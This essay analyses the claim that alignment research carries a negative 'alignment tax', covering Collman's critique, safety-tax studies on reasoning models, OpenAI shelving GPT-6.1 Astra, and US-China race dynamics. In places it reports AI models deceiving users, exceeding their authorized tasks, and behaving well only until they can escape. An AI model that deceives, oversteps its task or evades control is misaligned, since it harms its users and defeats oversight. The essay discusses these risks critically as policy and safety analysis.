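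Anthropic had helped test a method closely related to this one in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an attempt to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, the method gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering out the texts did. Retraining the model to recover the biology took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. The researchers measured success by how little other knowledge the model lost.

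The same standard makes sense for GRAM. Removing a module takes an ability away, so at best everything else works as well as before. GRAM could still have a commercial benefit, because a company could train one model and sell the full version to vetted laboratories and the restricted version to everyone else. According to AE Studio's *Media & writing* page, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named the work as a promising safety method in the company's position on open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. GRAM fits what Rosenblatt wrote in his July 2026 op-ed about cordoning off dangerous knowledge, but we have not seen a result showing that it improves capability.

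### Joe Collman's critique

The most thorough criticism of the negative alignment tax is Joe Collman's long comment under *Making a conservative case for alignment*. Collman, the commenter who offered ten-to-one odds on Republicans accepting a tax, liked AE Studio's interest in neglected approaches and its outreach to conservatives, but he thought the argument it was giving them was unsound.

He complained that the post made it too easy to slip between four different claims:

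- Some alignment research makes AI more capable.
- All alignment research does.
- Some body of research that does so would be enough to align much more powerful systems.
- Researchers are likely to complete such a body of research.

In Collman's view, AE Studio needs the last claim and has supported only the first. Whether this is fair depends on what Rosenblatt is asking for. A research grant is justified if the work might reduce the danger and might also pay for itself. But the post's message to conservatives was also that alignment "doesn't require slowing progress," which is true only if the research is sufficient and arrives before the dangerous systems do. RLHF can't establish this, particularly since AE Studio itself says that RLHF probably won't scale.

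Collman is more pessimistic than most people who work on alignment. Elsewhere on the site he guesses that most technical safety work is net negative, and he worries about methods that appear to work and then fail catastrophically. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who debated him, was not persuaded. A more optimistic reader might think success is much more likely than Collman does, but would still need evidence for the fourth claim.

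Collman also objected to a line AE Studio had quoted from Anthropic's 2022 paper, which calls behaving in an aligned fashion "just another capability." He replied that this describes what a system is able to do, whereas safety depends on what it tends to do. Nobody doubts that a superintelligent system could behave well if it were inclined to. Ability and tendency go together today because developers still struggle to make models able to do what people want. Collman expects that link to disappear once systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe on their own.

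This seems to us the most important objection, though Collman may push it too far. Customers pay for some dispositions, such as an AI agent's tendency to stay within its assigned task, and will presumably continue to. But they can pay only for behavior they can observe. A well-disposed model and one that behaves well only until it has a chance to escape are equally good products until that chance comes. The market therefore gives companies little reason to work on the difference between the two, which is the main subject of Rosenblatt's argument about control.

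His last objection is about definitions. Collman takes the alignment tax to be the gap between the lowest cost of building any system with a given level of capability and the lowest cost of building an aligned one:

tax = (lowest cost of an aligned system) − (lowest cost of any system)

An aligned system can't cost less to build than the cheapest equally capable system of any kind, because aligned systems are included in that comparison. The alignment tax therefore can't fall below zero, which is also the best case in the LessWrong entry on the term. The tax is exactly zero if the cheapest way to build a capable system happens to produce an aligned one.

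Neither Rosenblatt nor his colleagues replied beneath the comment, but they had already answered similar points in September 2024. Rosenblatt thought debating what "alignment tax" should mean risked becoming a dispute about definitions. He said AE Studio's claim was that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. That claim is coherent, and RLHF in 2022 probably satisfied it. It concerns what developers could build before and after a discovery, while Collman compares aligned and unaligned systems at the same moment. Collman's comparison is the relevant one for safety, because once a technique is public, people who don't care about alignment can use it too.

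AE Studio conceded much of this to another commenter, agreeing that capability gains from alignment research don't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It hoped for techniques whose safety and capability benefits are inseparable, so that anyone who wanted the most capable system would have to adopt them. It called the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic."

### What safety training costs reasoning models

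More recently, researchers have looked for the tax in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues took models that already reasoned well and trained them to refuse harmful requests. Training on short, direct refusals removed nearly all harmful answers but cut average accuracy on reasoning tests by roughly 30 percentage points. Training on examples that included reasoning about safety before the answer lowered accuracy less, by about 7 points, but left many more harmful answers.

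Other researchers have found much smaller losses. Zijun Wang and colleagues built *STAR-1* (2025), a set of 1,000 carefully chosen safety examples. On average, training on it improved safety scores by 40 percent across four tests and reduced reasoning ability by 1.1 percent. Yihao Xue and Baharan Mirzasoleiman reported in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) that restricting safety training to a small, simple set of changes to the model largely preserved its reasoning.

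The tax depends heavily on the method, and good methods bring it close to zero. This supports Rosenblatt against anyone who assumes that safety must make models much less capable. It also suggests that more research could lower the tax, which is a decent argument for funding it. But these studies mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and refusal is much easier to train and test than staying under control.

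### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest commercial test so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

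Rosenblatt sees this as a good example of poor alignment keeping a company from releasing a product. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is less useful to a business, however clever it is, and better alignment research might have let OpenAI release the product on time.

But OpenAI had a model capable enough to schedule for release, and held it back because of the company's own standard. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. That delay is an alignment tax. It was apparently modest in this case, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, but a company with lower standards could have released the earlier model without the initial delay.

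## Objections to presenting alignment as a race with China

A delay like OpenAI's matters more when a rival is close behind. Rosenblatt has China in mind, and he uses the rivalry to persuade officials to fund alignment. Critics of race framing argue that the race is largely imaginary, or that believing in it leads governments and companies to take more risks, whatever the speaker intended.

### The fund and the 2017 plan

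In June 2025 Rosenblatt wrote that China had announced an $8.2 billion fund "dedicated to centralized AI control research." Chinese officials describe an ordinary industrial fund. Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, report a senior official's statement that two ministries created it to speed up investment in AI infrastructure and cutting-edge technologies. According to an official at one of those ministries, cited in a South China Morning Post story carried by The Star, the fund buys stakes in companies throughout the AI supply chain, including computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and plans to invest in AI that acts in the physical world, often through robots. Some of its money comes from the state fund for the chip industry. Neither report mentions research on controlling AI.

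By December 2025 Rosenblatt and Berg were using the fund's proper name, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, and had dropped the claim about control research. But they still put the fund first among their evidence that China is "moving systematically" while American procurement neglects alignment. The fund is for computing power, data and robots, which shows that China wants capable AI but not that it is investing in alignment.

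The 2017 plan is better evidence, but for a weaker claim. China's State Council calls for "safe, reliable and controllable development" in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (English translation by the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, 2023). The phrase follows a list of dangers that includes lost jobs, damage to social ethics, invasions of privacy and trouble in international relations. A government could address most of these with licensing and censorship, without learning how to keep a highly intelligent system under control. The passage also presents control as something to pursue alongside vigorous development. It does not suggest that control makes AI more capable, which is what Rosenblatt and Berg say Beijing has understood.

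In the Las Vegas Review-Journal, Rosenblatt quoted Xi Jinping as saying that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and must remain controllable. If Xi means this, he may fund alignment research and get ahead, as Rosenblatt warns, but he may equally want an agreement.

Rosenblatt could have chosen stronger examples. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is in fact concerned with risks from the most advanced AI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is a top priority for the Party and that success would tie such systems, including how developers align them, to Party rule. This somewhat supports the idea that Beijing wants AI it can command, but making a chatbot follow the Party line is much easier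 than controlling a system more capable than its supervisors.

### Is there a race?

Critics dispute Johnson's claim that AGI is a Party priority. Their main case appears in Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces the story of a race largely to American companies. According to the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

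A claim can be true even if a company profits from it, so the evidence about China is more important. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is meant to spread AI through the economy, and Transformer points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 refers only to exploring paths to general AI, and the government has not concentrated the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

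Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for many years, makes a similar case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. When Washington offered to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which he thinks are about twice as good as Huawei's, Beijing declined so that its own chipmakers would have customers. He argues that a government trying to reach AGI first would have taken the chips. He also rejects the idea that American regulation would let China win, since China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States or Europe does. By his count, Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release.

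Another explanation for the refusal of the chips is that China is competing over a longer period. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander (2025) describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts a lag of a year or two in its models, spends about a decade catching up in chips, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, drones and robots sooner. Rosenblatt once held a similar view. He wrote in the Las Vegas Review-Journal that China was concentrating on replicating Western advances rather than seeking its own breakthroughs, but a few months later he was calling AI "the new space race."

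The United States and China are competing over AI, but the evidence that China is racing to build AGI is mixed. This weakens Rosenblatt's argument for urgency more than it weakens his case for alignment research, because the United States would need to control its own AI even if China were not racing.

The companies in Transformer's account invoke China mostly to get contracts or avoid rules, while Rosenblatt does so to get money for safety research. But an official whom Rosenblatt convinces that America is in a race has accepted the premise those companies rely on, and may hear from them more often. Describing AI as a race can also weaken the people in China who share his concerns. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very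 hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### How racing affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

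Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1, the highest level in the paper, sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to undercut the leader if

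*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if that number is above 1. The outcome is safer when the lead is longer or enmity is lower.

In an example with invented numbers, the first team has a capability of 0.6, the second has 0.5, and *e* = 1. If the first team chooses full safety (1.0), its score is −0.4. The second can then choose a safety level of 0.8 and win with a score of −0.3, which leaves the world with a 20 percent risk of disaster. Each team can keep retaking the lead by cutting its safety further, until the leader's safety is down to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If *e* is 0.1 instead, the second team gains nothing by choosing less safety, and the first can keep full safety.

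If Rosenblatt is right that safety adds to the score, the teams score 1.6 and 1.5 with full safety, and either would lower its own score by doing less. Racing would then be harmless, at least in this respect, and might even encourage alignment research.

But suppose that only half of the safety work helps a team compete in this way, and the other half slows it down as before. Both teams do the half that helps and skip nearly all the rest. With *e* = 1, the leader reaches a safety level of 0.6, with 0.5 from the half that helps and 0.1 from the extra work its lead allows. The risk of disaster falls from 90 percent to 40 percent, which is a good argument for finding alignment methods that make AI more capable. The remaining risk comes from the work that both teams skip because it would slow them down. The evidence on the alignment tax gives some reason to fear that this includes research on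 controlling much more powerful systems. If it does, a race will leave undone the work Rosenblatt cares about most.

If DARPA paid for unprofitable alignment research and shared the results, each team could be safer without falling behind. This seems to be the best defense of Rosenblatt's proposals, and it works even if the alignment tax is positive.

The problem is his argument for the funding, which is that an unaligned AGI would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one. He wants officials to worry about losing control of AGI as much as they worry about China. Read literally, though, the argument treats a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster, which is the definition of *e* = 1. An official who believes it has little reason to give up any chance of winning for the sake of safety.

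The model assumes a single contest with one winner, in which finishing first is decisive. Graylin thinks a lead in AI lasts weeks or months and brings no such power. If so, there is much less reason to cut corners. Still, there is some evidence that people behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a private risk, which could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came not only from a taste for risk but also from fear of falling behind and from what the opponent did. Players in a game are not governments, but talk of losing to China appeals to the same fear.

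Other critics doubt that racing benefits even a selfish country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that supporters of a race treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They object that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that one country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably shorten the time available for alignment, draw money and people away from safety research, and encourage secrecy. Rosenblatt's proposals would address the shortage of money but do less to give researchers enough time.

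A commenter on *Making a conservative case for alignment* made a related point with a dialogue about a game of chicken. One driver insists that steering is merely an engineering problem, so he will always be able to turn before the crash. His friend answers that the contest will tempt him to turn later and later. If the commenter is right, a country in a race may use better alignment as a reason to build more dangerous systems sooner, and end up no safer.

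### Who would run the Manhattan Project?

Another commenter on the post liked Rosenblatt's outreach but wondered how he would keep a Manhattan Project for alignment from advancing capabilities instead. The commenter wrote that members of Congress might sincerely want safety, but the project could still change direction if the person appointed to run it was more hawkish than they expected.

Rosenblatt's own op-ed in the Las Vegas Review-Journal makes this worry more plausible. He noted that Jacob Helberg wanted a Manhattan Project-style program to win the AI race. Helberg was a member of a congressional commission on competition with China, and Trump had chosen him for a senior State Department post. Rosenblatt wrote that the commission was right and that the project should prioritize both capabilities and alignment. That works if the two goals always support each other, but if they sometimes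 conflict, the people running a program that Congress created to beat China will probably choose capabilities.

The original Manhattan Project shows that a program justified by rivalry can outlast the reason for starting it. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered. Congress could reduce this danger for an alignment project by writing its purpose into law, funding alignment separately and having outsiders review the work. Rosenblatt has not said in detail how he would protect the project's purpose.

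### How much safety would cost the United States

Alexander accepts the race framing for the sake of argument and asks how much safety rules would slow America down. He estimated in 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. The main American safety bills would require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic abilities. He put the cost of testing at perhaps $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or about a thousandth of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for the next round of rules and concluded that America's computing advantage would fall from tenfold to about 9.8-fold.

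He thinks chip exports matter far more. He cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Open sales of advanced chips could cut that to about twice as much. Rosenblatt also favors strict export controls, so the two agree on what is probably the bigger issue.

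Alexander's figures cover modest rules, not the cost of solving alignment. He puts the American lead at one or two years of progress. A one-month delay, roughly what OpenAI seems to have accepted when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, would use up 4 to 8 percent of that. The lead may also have shrunk since he wrote. Graylin said in mid-2026 that a Chinese food delivery company had trained a model only a few months behind the American ones, using only Huawei chips. Still, if Alexander is even roughly right, Rosenblatt could defend the safety measures now under discussion without claiming a negative alignment tax, by telling Republicans that the measures cost little and are worth it.

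Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees with Rosenblatt that more alignment and security work would help the United States win, because people will not make full use of AI they can't trust. But he disagrees with those who put winning ahead of human survival and control over the future. The order matters if the two goals conflict, because someone who wants alignment only to help America win has no reason to keep funding it once it stops helping.

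### Xi's fears and the 2026 talks

Rosenblatt has never argued only for going faster. Before the 2024 election, he wrote in a forum comment that Republicans he met in Washington were more willing than many effective altruists there to consider how to use Xi Jinping's probable fear of AI. He gave City Journal three reasons Xi might be afraid. The only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is extremely worried about existential risk, and Xi reportedly listens to him. Henry Kissinger went to Beijing shortly before his death to warn Xi about AI. An authoritarian ruler would also hate to lose control to a machine. But Rosenblatt added that the subject might be only "priority number 20 or 100" for Xi, and that it is hard to trust anything coming out of China.

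Rosenblatt hoped that Trump could use this fear to make China slow down. *Making a conservative case for alignment* bases the strategy on what it calls the Pottinger Paradox, the idea that authoritarian leaders respond better to strength than to accommodation. America would lead in both capability and safety and negotiate from there. The race model gives this some support, since a longer lead leaves more room for precautions. But the strategy works only if the leader uses its lead for safety and its rival doesn't respond by speeding up. Rosenblatt recognized the risk of China speeding up when he warned against forcing it into a zero-sum race. It is hard to heed that warning while telling Americans, as he did on the podcast, that the two countries are effectively at war.

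Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite the same shutdown tests as Rosenblatt but argue that China would cheat on any agreement, that verification is almost impossible, and that America should go as fast as it can. Their objection to relying on China's word is serious, but it is weaker against measures that both countries would want anyway. Graylin suggests hotlines for AI emergencies and shared warnings about security flaws, since neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have powerful models.

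The two governments have at least begun to talk. In spring 2026 Transformer cited a Wall Street Journal report that they were considering official discussions of AI, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had written that the real danger to AI safety was another country setting the global standard. Trump met Xi in Beijing that May and said afterward that they had discussed cooperating on AI. Graylin, speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations, thought they had discussed safety guardrails against terrorists and hackers, not regulation in general. Rosenblatt had hoped Trump would find a broader common interest in Xi's fear of losing control. Keeping powerful models away from criminals wouldn't require either country to slow down or to solve alignment first.
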